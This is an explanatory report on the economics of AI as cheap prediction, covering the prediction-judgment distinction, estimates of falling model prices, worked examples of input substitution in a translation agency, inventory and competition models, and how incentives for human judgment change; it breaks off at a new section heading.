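# Cheaper AI prediction and the slow arrival of its economic gains: input prices, complementary investments and timing

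## What does it mean to say that AI makes prediction cheaper?

Economists often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a fall in the price of prediction. Prediction here means using available information to estimate missing information. The missing information can be about the future, such as next month's demand for umbrellas, or about the present, such as the cause of a patient's rash or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Firms need such estimates all the time and have mostly paid people to make them, so a technology that supplies them cheaply changes what firms buy, whom they hire and how they arrange work. Earlier technologies of similar reach, such as electricity and computers, took years or decades to raise output by much. Economists disagree about whether AI will be as slow.

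### The parts of a decision

A prediction has value only when someone uses it to make a decision. The University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans used the choice of whether to carry an umbrella as an example in an interview, UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*. The data are readings from satellites and weather stations. The prediction is the forecast an app computes from them, such as a 30 percent chance of rain. Judgment means working out how much each possible outcome is worth, including how unpleasant it is to get soaked and how much of a nuisance it is to carry an umbrella in the sun. The action is taking the umbrella or leaving it at home.

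A forecast alone does not determine whether someone should take an umbrella, because the choice also depends on how they value the outcomes. Suppose Anna counts a soaking as a loss of 10, a needless umbrella as a loss of 2, and an umbrella in the rain as no loss. At a 30 percent chance of rain, her average loss is 3 (0.3 × 10) if she leaves the umbrella at home and 1.4 (0.7 × 2) if she takes it, so she takes it. Ben has the same forecast, but he owns a good raincoat and counts a soaking as a loss of only 3. His average loss is 0.9 if he leaves the umbrella and 1.4 if he takes it, so he leaves it.

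Gans adds that before weather apps, most people followed a fixed rule, always or never carrying an umbrella, instead of deciding each day. If it rains on three days in ten, Anna's best rule is to always carry one, at an average loss of 1.4 a day. A perfect forecast would save her all of that loss, and it would save Ben 0.9 a day. Cheap prediction therefore replaces fixed rules with decisions, and its value depends on each person's judgment.

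*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) adds the division between prediction and judgment to the standard model of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action x to get the highest expected payoff u(x, θ), where θ is a state of the world she cannot observe, such as whether a card payment is honest or fraudulent. Prediction gives her a better estimate of θ. Textbooks treat u as known, but the paper assumes that someone has to spend time and effort finding it out, and calls that work judgment. A bank that is unsure about a payment, for example, has to weigh the harm of refusing an honest customer against the harm of paying a thief. The paper also assumes that only a human can do this weighing, arguing that no AI of the time could work out the values people carry in their heads. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

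### A falling price and what it does to everything else

The framing grew out of the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme for science-based start-ups, where Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb kept meeting founders who said they were doing AI. Gans recalls that the three wanted to make an exciting term "completely boring". The start-ups used machine learning, a branch of computational statistics that finds patterns in examples and uses them to fill in missing information. The economists set out the idea in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 and in the book *Prediction Machines* in 2018.

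*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2016) argues that when something gets cheaper, people use more of it, including in places where nobody had thought of using it. It compares prediction with arithmetic. Computers made arithmetic cheap, which first helped accountants and later turned photography from a chemical process into a computational one. Driving, similarly, became a prediction problem. Engineers used to program vehicles with if-then rules, which worked in warehouses but failed on city streets, where the list of possible situations is endless. They then recorded human drivers over millions of miles and trained a system to predict what a human driver would do.

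The other claim is about the things that people use alongside prediction or in place of it. An input, or factor of production, is anything a firm uses to produce, such as labour, machines, software or prediction, and its factor price is what one unit costs. Two inputs are substitutes if firms want less of one when the other gets cheaper, and complements if they want more. Agrawal used golf to explain complements in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *The Economics of AI* (2024). When clubs get cheaper, people buy more clubs and then want more balls. Machine prediction is a substitute for human prediction. Its complements, on the Toronto view, are data, judgment and the ability to act.

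Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe one occupation that lost from cheaper prediction and one that gained. London taxi drivers spent two to four years learning "The Knowledge", every address in the city and the shortest route between any two. They were selling a prediction that route-finding apps now give to anyone with a phone, so their knowledge sets them apart far less. Brain surgeons gained because better predictions improve the service they sell. A pen-like camera from ODS Medical estimates during an operation whether a patch of tissue is cancerous, so the surgeon can remove more of the tumour and less healthy brain.

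In a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping Economics*, Goldfarb said that *Prediction Machines* had given too little weight to its own point about unexpected uses. He and his co-authors had concentrated on how to identify prediction problems inside an organisation and on the data and judgment that go with them, but he now thought the unexpected uses were perhaps the biggest idea. He had not foreseen how soon language and computer code would become prediction problems. He had also expected driverless cars earlier, and radiologists, whom the book discussed as candidates for disruption, are still at work.

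### Words for the gains

Some complements to prediction are physical, such as a car with the right sensors. Others are what economists call intangible capital, which means lasting productive assets with no physical form, such as software, skills and ways of organising work. A hospital that spends a year teaching its nurses to act on a machine's diagnoses has built intangible capital, though its accounts will probably show only a year of training costs.

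A general purpose technology is one that people use widely, keeps improving and leads to inventions in the industries that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995. Agrawal and his co-authors apply it to AI because so many occupations involve making decisions under uncertainty. Teachers, for example, decide how to teach a class, and janitors decide how to deal with a mess.

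To judge whether such a technology has made an economy richer, economists look at productivity, which they measure in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. If ten hours of work in a bakery produce 200 loaves, labour productivity is 20 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a second oven and the same ten hours produce 240 loaves, labour productivity rises by a fifth. TFP rises by less, and perhaps not at all, because the oven is an input too.

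### Does the word still fit?

Language models were the first hard test of the idea that AI is prediction, since writing an essay does not look like forecasting. Gans holds that it is also prediction. In IESE's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an interview at the Spanish business school, he described a chatbot as taking the chunk of words in the prompt and predicting the right chunk to follow. In a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *The Disruptive Economics of AI* (2025), Goldfarb said that ChatGPT predicts the words that are "most helpful, honest, and harmless" in response to a query. This involves more than prediction, because somebody had to decide what counts as helpful. Goldfarb accepts this, saying that a firm that chooses an AI supplier hands over part of its judgment to that supplier.

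Attaching action to prediction is even easier. In 2024 the US Council of Economic Advisers pointed out in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* that a language model that answers a customer's complaint can also, in a different setting, issue the refund. AI agents go much further. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes systems that take a general instruction, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within months, and then form and carry out the plan themselves. The 2018 book said that "Prediction does not get us HAL", meaning the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That claim is much less convincing in 2026, when systems write software and pursue long tasks with little supervision.

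A defender can answer that agents still rely on prediction, because the model at their core estimates, piece by piece, what text or command should come next. But training with rewards changes what the model estimates. As the technology analyst Azeem Azhar explained to the economist Paul Krugman in *Talking with Azeem Azhar*, laboratories now also train models by setting them tasks, such as producing code that works, and rewarding success. A model trained only on text estimates what a person would have written. After training with rewards, its output leans towards whatever earned the reward, even if no person has ever written anything like it. One can call this "predicting the successful action", but by that definition every choice anyone makes is a prediction, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of task from another.

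A reader raised the economic side of this objection in a 2016 comment under the original article, arguing that prediction complements judgment when it concerns the state of the world and replaces judgment when it concerns what a person would do. If an app forecasts rain, Anna still has to judge whether staying dry is worth the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. She no longer has to make that judgment if the app uses a year of data on her leaving the house to predict whether she would take the umbrella, and nobody has to ask how much she minds getting wet. The driverless car, one of the article's examples, works in the second way.

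Goldfarb concedes that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgment, but notes that there may never be enough data, that tastes change, and that nobody observes how the choice not made would have turned out. People also still have to tell an agent what they want and check on it occasionally. Agrawal goes further in Euchner and Agrawal (2025), *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, maintaining that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. The three economists make narrower claims in their models. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, showed that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers it for others. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they distinguished the ability to spot an opportunity to start or improve something, which always gains from better cognitive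 tools, from the ability to know which action to take in a given situation, which may not.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reject the Toronto models' assumption that judgment stays with people. They argue that once systems plan, act and learn on their own, machines take over much of that judgment. The scarce complement then becomes verification, which means checking that an agent did the right thing and answering for it if it did not. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. They see this pattern in early adoption, which clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the output in seconds. Their claim of a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check depends on checking remaining human work.

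Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks what happens if machines can evaluate cheaply as well as predict cheaply, so that a firm that used to inspect a tenth of its transactions can inspect them all. He expects evaluation to become abundant before good grounds for decisions do. In a test he cites, nine leading language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Hill also distinguishes evaluation from authorisation, which means committing an organisation's money or name, and the cost of evaluation can fall without the cost of authorisation falling too.

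"Prediction" now describes the inner workings of these systems better than it describes what firms buy. Firms will still use more of an input whose price falls, and rearrange other inputs around it, whether the input is a forecast or a finished piece of software. But human judgment won't necessarily become more valuable, because AI substitutes for some of it. The value moves to whatever machines still supply badly or not at all, which may be verification, legal responsibility, private data or physical capacity. The timing of the gains could change too. A firm has to change its procedures to benefit from a forecast, but it may have less to change if it hands an entire task to an agent, unless checking the agent's work causes new delays.

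### From cheap prediction to late gains

The argument that AI's economic gains will come late has five steps. First, the price of prediction falls steeply. Second, firms respond by wanting more of the inputs that complement prediction and less of those that substitute for it. Third, these changes are worthwhile only when firms make them together. For example, a clinic that gets its diagnoses in seconds but keeps its old appointment schedule still makes patients wait weeks for treatment. Fourth, making many changes together takes years, because somebody has to work out what the new arrangement should be. Fifth, productivity and incomes therefore rise well after the technology arrives, and measured productivity may even dip first.

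Gans uses the history of electricity to support the claim that AI's economic gains take time to arrive. Thomas Edison turned on his light bulb in 1879, but twenty years later only a small fraction of American factories and homes had electric power. By Gans's account, manufacturers were soon convinced that electricity was cheaper than steam, but it took decades to discover that it allowed large, flat factories away from expensive city land. Kevin Bryan, Gans's colleague at Toronto, revisited the older books on AI in a June 2026 episode of Justified Posteriors and found them too pessimistic about the technology and too optimistic about how fast it would spread.

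The comparison with electricity may be misleading, though. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in March, a minister said that factories had to be reorganised before they gained much from electricity, while language models go straight to individuals, who find uses that nobody planned. The minister estimated that 800 million to a billion people use them each week.

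## How does a lower price of prediction change a firm's mix of capital and labour?

The argument that AI's gains will come late begins with a steep fall in the price of prediction. How much a firm changes in response depends partly on how steep that fall is. Published estimates range from 7 percent to more than 90 percent a year, mainly because researchers hold different things constant when they compare prices from year to year.

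### How fast is the price falling?

Most firms that use large AI models rent them and pay by the token, a chunk of text of about three-quarters of a word. Suppliers publish prices per million tokens. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft from April 2026, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 models that five leading suppliers released between March 2023 and March 2026. They fitted a trend to 19 of the 21 and found that list prices fell by about 24.5 percent a year. The decline was about 38.5 percent a year when they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge.

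Both trends are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for list prices runs from a fall of 46 percent a year to a rise of 6 percent, and for adjusted prices from a fall of 56 percent to a fall of 14 percent. The trends also depend on which models are counted. Bontadini and colleagues left out R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in January 2025 at about 3 percent of the launch price of OpenAI's GPT-4, because they saw the low price as a newcomer's attempt to win customers. But firms that were free to switch to R1 did get that price.

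Dividing by the score is also a weak way to adjust for quality, because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year from about 137 in September 2024, so the adjustment now lowers the price by only about a tenth each year. The scale's makers set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes GPT-5 about 15 percent better. If they had set the same two models at 30 and 50, GPT-5 would count as 67 percent better, and its adjusted price would be much lower relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

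*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how much list prices rise with capability and then compares prices at equal capability, producing what economists call a hedonic index. The index fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. Zhu also followed the same models from month to month, as US statisticians do for software in the consumer price index, and found a fall of only 7 percent a year. The two estimates differ because suppliers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so the index falls in the months when new models arrive. It did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

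The hedonic estimate depends on which tests are used to measure capability. Six of the ten tests that anchor Zhu's capability scale showed a pattern consistent with the answers having been in the models' training data. Excluding those six barely changes the ranking of models but reduces the estimated price fall. Zhu estimated the fall with and without them, using three methods of handling errors in the capability scores, and the six estimates range from 29 to 59 percent a year.

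Epoch AI's own estimate of the fall in cost is far larger, at 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI's cost fell four times faster than DNA sequencing's ever did, and 54 times faster than electricity's did in the century up to 1973.

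Most of the difference comes from assumptions about what buyers want. Someone who buys the best new phone every year pays about the same each time, while someone happy with what a 2023 phone could do pays less every year. Bontadini and colleagues follow the first kind of buyer and count some of the improvement as a fall in price. Roodman and Bye follow the second kind and measure the cost of answering a question rather than the price of a token, so a model that needs fewer tokens per answer counts as cheaper. Zhu found that the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37 or 57 percent a year, depending on the level.

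| What the comparison holds constant | Source | Fall per year | Time for a 90 percent fall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Zhu | 7% | 33 years |
| Being a leading model at launch | Bontadini and colleagues | 24.5% | 8 years |
| Points on the capability score | Bontadini and colleagues | 38.5% | nearly 5 years |
| Estimated capability (hedonic index) | Zhu | 40% | 4.5 years |
| A test score, reached in the cheapest way | Roodman and Bye | 92% | 11 months |

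A firm that sorts invoices needs a fixed standard of work, so the last row best matches the fall in price it sees, though that fall slows with time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score drops by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. A firm that always needs the strongest model may see no fall at all. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of running the leading models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, although the price of any given level of performance is falling.

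There are two reasons for caution about all these figures. First, AI companies have been selling at a loss, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, so investors may be subsidising some of the fall in price, and that subsidy could end. Second, the figures give the price of answering a test question, which is different from the price of a finished piece of work. Zhu looked for a fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task and could not establish one, though the data covered few of the cheapest models and relied on a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses. If firms pay for several attempts and a human check, the price of usable output falls more slowly than the price of an answer.

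### From a price to a yearly cost

The user cost of equipment is what a firm gives up by owning and using it for a year, which is the return the money could have earned elsewhere plus the value the equipment loses. Suppose a hospital buys a $100,000 server to run its own diagnostic model. It could earn 8 percent on the money elsewhere, the server wears out at 20 percent a year, and the price of an equivalent new server falls by 30 percent a year. The user cost in the first year is $100,000 × (0.08 + 0.20 + 0.30), or $58,000. If server prices were steady, it would be $28,000.

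When server prices fall quickly, owning a server is therefore expensive now, because the owner bears the loss in value, but buying one next year will be cheaper. This gives the hospital a reason to rent or wait. Bontadini and colleagues use the same formula, measuring the price fall relative to the price of the firm's output. Their draft puts a minus sign before that term, but the sign should be plus according to the definitions in its footnote.

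When a firm rents capital, it leaves these calculations to the supplier, who has to charge enough to cover the user cost. If suppliers compete and the rates of return and wear stay the same, rental prices and purchase prices fall together. Bontadini and colleagues rely on this when they use the price of tokens to measure what AI capital costs the firms that use it.

### How the firm responds

A translation agency might spend $100 on each document, $10 on machine prediction of the translated text and $90 on translators. Its output per dollar is highest when the last dollar spent on the machine adds as much as the last dollar spent on people. If the price of machine prediction falls by 90 percent, a dollar buys ten times as much of it, so the agency moves money towards it. Each extra unit of prediction helps less than the one before, and this shift, called the substitution effect, stops when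 the last dollar spent on the machine again adds as much as the last dollar spent on people.

How far the agency goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly the ratio of two inputs responds to their relative price. When prediction gets ten times cheaper compared with wages, the ratio of prediction to labour rises by a factor of 10^σ. That is about 3 if σ is 0.5 and 100 if σ is 2. If σ is the same at every price, the new cost per document, as a fraction of the old, is

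c = [s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

where s is prediction's original share of cost (here 0.1) and p is its new price as a fraction of the old (also 0.1). Labour per document becomes c^σ times what it was, as long as wages stay the same.

With σ = 0.5, the cost per document falls by 13 percent, to about $87. The agency uses nearly three times as much machine prediction but spends only $3 per document on it, so prediction's share of cost drops from 10 percent to about 3.4 percent. Labour per document falls by 7 percent. With σ = 2, the cost per document falls by 47 percent, to about $53. The agency uses 28 times as much prediction, which makes up 53 percent of its cost, and labour per document falls by 72 percent.

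An agency that changed nothing would save $9 on the cheaper predictions, cutting its bill from $100 to $91. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, rearranging the work saves only about $4 more, so the agency loses little by waiting. If σ is 2, rearranging saves another $38, which is most of the gain. Firms therefore have to change how they work to gain a great deal from cheaper prediction.

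Further price falls save little when σ is low. If prediction became completely free, the agency with σ = 0.5 would still pay $81 per document, only 19 percent less than at the start, because it would have to pay people for work the machine cannot take over. With σ = 2, the cost per document would fall towards zero as the price of prediction did.

The number of translators the agency employs also depends on how its customers respond to price. If the agency passes the saving on in lower prices, customers order more and it needs more of every input, which is called the scale effect. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by one percent. Orders then grow by a factor of c^(−ε), and multiplying this by labour per document gives total employment of c^(σ−ε) times its old level. Since c is below 1, employment rises only if ε is greater than σ.

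When the price of prediction falls, the agency with σ = 0.5 gains 7 percent more jobs if its demand elasticity is 1 and loses 3 percent if it is 0.3. With σ = 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, the agency loses 47 percent of its jobs. The same fall in price can therefore add jobs at one firm and cut nearly half of them at another, even if both face the same demand elasticity.

With only two inputs, cheaper prediction always reduces labour per document, so the example cannot show labour that complements prediction in the production process itself. Suppose instead that the $90 consists of $10 for revisers, who correct machine drafts, and $80 for translators, who work from scratch. Every machine draft needs a fixed amount of revising, and σ between revised drafts and work from scratch is 2. When machine prediction gets 90 percent cheaper, a revised draft gets 45 percent cheaper, because the reviser's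 pay, which was half the cost, stays the same. The agency shifts towards revised drafts, using 2.4 times as much revising per document and 26 percent less translating from scratch. Its total labour per document falls by 7 percent, as in the agency with σ = 0.5.

### What the estimates suggest about σ

Bontadini and colleagues estimated how firms have responded to changes in the price of earlier kinds of capital. They used data for nine industries, from manufacturing to finance, in ten countries of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and compared average changes over 1998 to 2007 and 2011 to 2019. They sorted inputs into digital capital (computers, communications equipment and software), other physical capital, intangible capital other than software, and labour. They left out the information industry, where software is the main product.

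With four inputs, a single σ can't describe how a firm responds to a price change, because the firm adjusts all four at once. Bontadini and colleagues therefore report the Morishima elasticity, which measures how the ratio of two inputs changes when the price of one of them changes, with all other prices constant and the firm free to adjust its other inputs. The elasticity can depend on which price changes, so the ratio of labour to software may respond differently to the price of software than to wages.

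If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, a firm buys more of the input that gets cheaper, but its spending on that input still falls relative to the other. All twelve elasticities that Bontadini and colleagues report are between 0.38 and 0.89. The elasticity between labour and digital capital, when the price of digital capital changes, is 0.59. So if digital capital gets 10 percent cheaper, a firm uses about 6 percent more of it per worker and spends about 4 percent less on it relative to wages. Nearly all of the rise in digital capital per worker comes from buying more digital capital, since labour per unit of output falls by only 0.2 percent.

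They explain the low values with the example of a video of people dancing. Software may take over all the coding that turns a performance into a broadcast, replacing people completely in that task. The video still needs dancers, however, and cheap code is no use without them. Industry data combine substitution within tasks with substitution between tasks, and the limited substitution between tasks keeps the total low. The weak-link argument applies the same idea to a whole economy.

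They also simulated the next 40 years. When the price of digital capital falls by 10 percent a year, its share of cost shrinks to zero within 30 years and labour's share rises. Labour's share rises further if intangible capital gets cheaper too. Digital capital's share reaches zero partly because their equation subtracts the same amount for each year's price fall, however small the share has become. In the translation agency with σ = 0.5, the share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A rising share for labour does not mean more jobs, since in that agency labour's share of cost rises from 90 percent to nearly 97 percent while labour per document falls.

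Bontadini and colleagues raise most of the reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI. The capital in their data is mostly ordinary computers and software, which could do much less of people's work than AI can. If AI takes over tasks that needed human judgement, the elasticities could rise above 1, and labour's share would then fall. Digital capital also got only 0.6 percent cheaper a year between 2011 and 2019, so applying the estimates to falls of 10 or 20 percent a year means extrapolating far beyond the data.

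Measurement problems also lower the estimates. National accounts treat most rented computing as purchased services, not capital, so an industry that moves its software to the cloud seems to use less digital capital than it does. The estimates also cannot separate firms that had already paid to reorganise from those that had not, because no statistical office fully measures organisational capital.

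Bontadini and colleagues expect worldwide revenue from AI software and services to grow from $72 billion in 2025 to about $1.9 trillion in 2035 while the price keeps falling, which is hard to reconcile with the elasticities in their draft. With σ below 1, a firm that already uses AI would spend a smaller share of its costs on it as the price fell. Spending could still rise if many firms start using AI or if it spreads to tasks that software could not do before, but a fixed σ does not capture either change. An elasticity of around 0.5 therefore describes firms' use of the last generation of software reasonably well, but it is a weak guide to how they will use agents that take over whole tasks.

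### Stock, space and spare time

The translation agency uses prediction to make its product. Many firms instead use it to decide how much to make, and there it replaces the spare stock, space and staff that they keep because they don't know what will happen.

If a shop orders umbrellas once a month and buys exactly what it expects to sell, it runs out about half the time. To have enough in 95 months out of 100, it needs extra stock, called safety stock, equal to 1.645 times the standard deviation of its forecast errors, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 100 umbrellas, the safety stock is about 165. If better prediction cuts the standard deviation to 60, the shop needs only about 99.

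The 66 umbrellas the shop no longer keeps are capital, with a user cost. If each costs $10 and a year of storage, lost interest and damage comes to a quarter of that, the shop saves about $165 a year, and a chain of 1,000 such shops saves about $165,000. The shop could also use the better forecast to run out less often. To have enough in 99 months out of 100, it would need 2.326 times its forecast error, or about 140 umbrellas, which is still fewer than it kept before. How much the stock shrinks therefore depends on the owner's judgment of how much it matters to turn customers away.

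Better prediction could also reduce the space needed for waiting. Tyson's *What ‘Cheap Prediction’ means for Enterprise* describes Gans's favourite example, the airport. Passengers don't know how long the journey and the queues will take, so they arrive early, and airports have built large halls with shops and restaurants to hold them. Terminals for private jets are sparse because their passengers hardly wait. A good prediction of each traveller's journey could replace some of the seats, floor space and shops, although shops earn the airport income. The comparison with private jets overstates the role of prediction, since a private jet, unlike a scheduled flight, can wait for a late passenger. Gans thinks many offices resemble public airports, full of people waiting for the phone to ring.

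### When every firm has the forecast

*AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) models firms whose product cannot be stored, such as restaurants. Each firm is too small to affect the market price and must hire workers before it knows what demand will be. Its capital is fixed in the short run, so a forecast is valuable only because the firm can change the number of workers in response. Gans therefore concludes that AI raises the productivity of the inputs a firm can adjust quickly, which in most firms means labour.

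In his example, demand is equally likely to be low or high. Without a forecast, each firm plans for average demand, making 500 units and spending $250 on labour. The price turns out to be either $0.50 or $1.50, and the firm's average profit is $250. If one firm buys a perfect forecast, it makes 250 units when the price will be $0.50 and 750 when it will be $1.50. It still makes 500 units on average, but its average profit rises to $312.50.

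Its average spending on labour rises by the same quarter, to $312.50, although it produces no more than before. Each extra worker adds less output than the last, so the busy months take much more additional labour than the quiet months save. Here a technology that predicts demand raises labour per unit of output, a result one would not expect from the simple substitution effect.

The gain from the forecast shrinks as more firms buy it. Firms that have it expand when demand is high and cut back when demand is low, so the product's price varies less, ranging from about $0.67 to $1.33 once every firm has the forecast. The forecast is then worth about $28 to each firm, down from $62.50 for the first buyer. A firm that paid $40 for it would therefore gain at first but lose money once every firm had it.

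Average output may also change, depending on how quickly the output added by each extra worker falls. If that amount falls quickly, firms with forecasts cut back more in bad times than they expand in good times, so average output falls and the average price rises. Firms without forecasts then earn more, and fewer firms buy forecasts than would be best for the industry as a whole. If the amount falls slowly, average output rises, the average price falls, and firms without forecasts earn less, which gives them more reason to buy. Gans therefore doubts that competition will always push firms to adopt AI, as it usually does with technology that only cuts costs.

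A firm may get the forecast without paying for it. When many firms hire based on their predictions, wages rise before a busy period, and a rival can guess from wages that demand will be high. In the long run, when firms can also adjust their capital, Gans finds that AI generally lowers the average price and raises average output.

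## Why do incentives, decision rights and the value of talent change too?

When a firm buys more prediction, people still do much of the work of deciding how to use it. Cheaper prediction can therefore change which skills a firm values, how it pays for them and who makes its decisions. The direction of these changes depends on whether better prediction makes human judgment more or less useful.

### When judgment becomes worth paying for

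In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse each card payment. They give no numbers, so suppose the bank earns $2 when it approves an honest payment, loses $100 when it approves a fraud, and neither gains nor loses when it refuses a fraud. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $1 if customers simply pay another way and $30 if they tend to leave for another bank. The bank thinks the two costs are equally likely. Its staff can exercise judgment, which here means studying what customers do after a refusal to find out which cost is right.

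If 1 percent of payments are fraudulent and the bank can't tell which, approving a payment earns 98 cents on average (0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $100). Refusing it loses an average of 99 cents if refusing a good payment costs $1, or $29.70 if it costs $30. The bank approves everything in either case, so a study to find out that cost is worth nothing.

Now suppose the bank buys a model that flags 5 percent of payments, and 15 percent of the flagged ones are fraudulent. The bank loses $13.30 on average when it approves a flagged payment. When it refuses one, it loses an average of 85 cents if a wrong refusal costs $1, or $25.50 if a wrong refusal costs $30. It should therefore refuse if the cost is low and approve if it is high. Without the study, it refuses and loses $13.18 on average. With the study, it loses $7.08, so the study is worth about $6.10 per flagged payment.

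The model and the study are complements because each raises the return on the other. For every 1,000 payments, the study alone is worth nothing, and the model alone is worth about $6 because refusing the flagged payments is barely better than approving them. Together they are worth about $311.

Better prediction doesn't always raise the value of judgment. In fraud detection, the value of knowing the cost depends on how much fraud there is in the group the model flags.

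| Fraud in the group | Best action if a wrong refusal costs $1 | Best action if it costs $30 | Value of knowing the cost, per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | approve | approve | $0 |
| 5% | refuse | approve | $1.08 |
| 15% | refuse | approve | $6.10 |
| 20% | refuse | approve | $2.80 |
| 30% | refuse | refuse | $0 |

The cost of refusing an honest customer matters only if the fraud rate is between about 3 and 24 percent, and it matters most at almost exactly 15 percent. As a model improves, it sorts payments into groups that are nearly all honest or nearly all fraudulent, so the bank needs the study less. With a perfect model, the bank would never refuse an honest customer and wouldn't need to know what that costs.

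Agrawal and colleagues proved a more general result about choosing between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a doctor can prescribe a standard drug, worth 10 to every patient, or a strong drug with side effects, worth 16 if it suits the patient's condition and 0 if it doesn't. The patient has one of two equally likely conditions. For each condition there is an even chance that the strong drug is worth its side effects, and the doctor has to think it through to find out. A scan can show which condition the patient has.

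The strong drug is worth 8 on average, so a doctor without more information prescribes the standard one. The scan alone doesn't help, because the strong drug is still worth 8 on average whichever condition it shows. If she works out whether the strong drug suits each condition but has no scan, she prescribes it only when it suits both, which is a quarter of the time, and the average value rises to 11.5. If she also has the scan, she prescribes it whenever it suits the patient's actual condition, and the average rises to 13. The scan therefore adds 1.5 if she has worked out which conditions the drug suits, and nothing otherwise.

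Thinking also takes time, which is treated as a loss in the model. If thinking through one condition loses more than about 23 percent of the treatment's value, the doctor never does it and the scan is worthless. As she gets faster, the scan becomes more valuable, up to about 1.85 when the loss is 8 percent. With smaller losses, the scan's value falls back to 1.5, because a very fast doctor will consider both conditions even without a scan, and further speed then helps her more without the scan than with it. Prediction and judgment are therefore complements in this model unless judgment is very slow or very quick. The paper's introduction mentions only the exception for slow judgment, and its formal proposition gives only the one for quick judgment.

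The model also assumes that the doctor has to think afresh for every patient, but people often work out the right action once and then program it into a machine. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this when they discuss complicated jobs with many possible situations. In common situations, firms already know the best action, so a machine can take it. When the AI can't identify the situation, the best choice is a standard fallback, which a machine can also carry out. People handle the situations in between, which the AI can identify but for which nobody has yet worked out the best action. Better AI brings more situations into this middle group, which raises the demand for judgment, but it also gives firms more examples of human judgment to turn into new rules.

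### Paying for something that is hard to measure

If judgment becomes more valuable, firms have to give people a reason to exercise it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this is difficult. When a firm ties pay closely to the part of a job that it can measure, people neglect the parts that it can't, so a fixed salary may work better than a bonus. For example, if the bank paid its analysts for every fraud they stopped, they would refuse every flagged payment. If a wrong refusal costs $30, the bank would then lose an average of $25.50 per flagged payment instead of $13.30.

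Managers have the same problem with the goals they set for whole organisations. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), the Columbia University economist Andrea Prat applied a 1999 model by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole to AI. In that model, a simple, measurable goal gives a leader a strong reason to work hard but may be the wrong goal. A broad goal is closer to what the organisation wants, but it is harder to tell whether the leader has achieved it, so the incentive is weaker.

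Prat gives the example of a university that uses AI to choose its students. A model trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades fairly well. But the university wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances over the following decades, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to that. The university could reward its admissions office for admitting students who get high grades, which is easy to check but may bring in the wrong students. Rewarding the office for the university's long-term reputation would match the goal, but the office's contribution would be hard to judge, and the office would have little reason to adopt the new technology.

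Prat argues that as AI gets cheaper, getting people to predict well becomes a smaller problem relative to getting them to judge well, which favours pay that rewards judgment. He presents this as a possible lesson of the model. The lesson leaves open how a university could reward a judgment whose results take 20 years to appear.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that incentives change partly because a contract can specify what to do in situations both sides can describe in advance, but not in situations that need judgment. They therefore expect more pay and promotion to depend on a manager's own assessment and on trust built up over time. They expect a similar change in contracts with outside suppliers. A supplier paid a fixed price has no reason to spend time thinking about a difficult case, so a buyer who wants judgment has to cover the supplier's costs. The supplier then has less reason to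 keep those costs down.

Machines also tend to take over measurable work first. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that a task is easier to delegate to a machine if someone can state its goal precisely. People are then left with the work that is hardest to measure, so bonuses based on numbers would suit fewer jobs.

### When technology measures the worker

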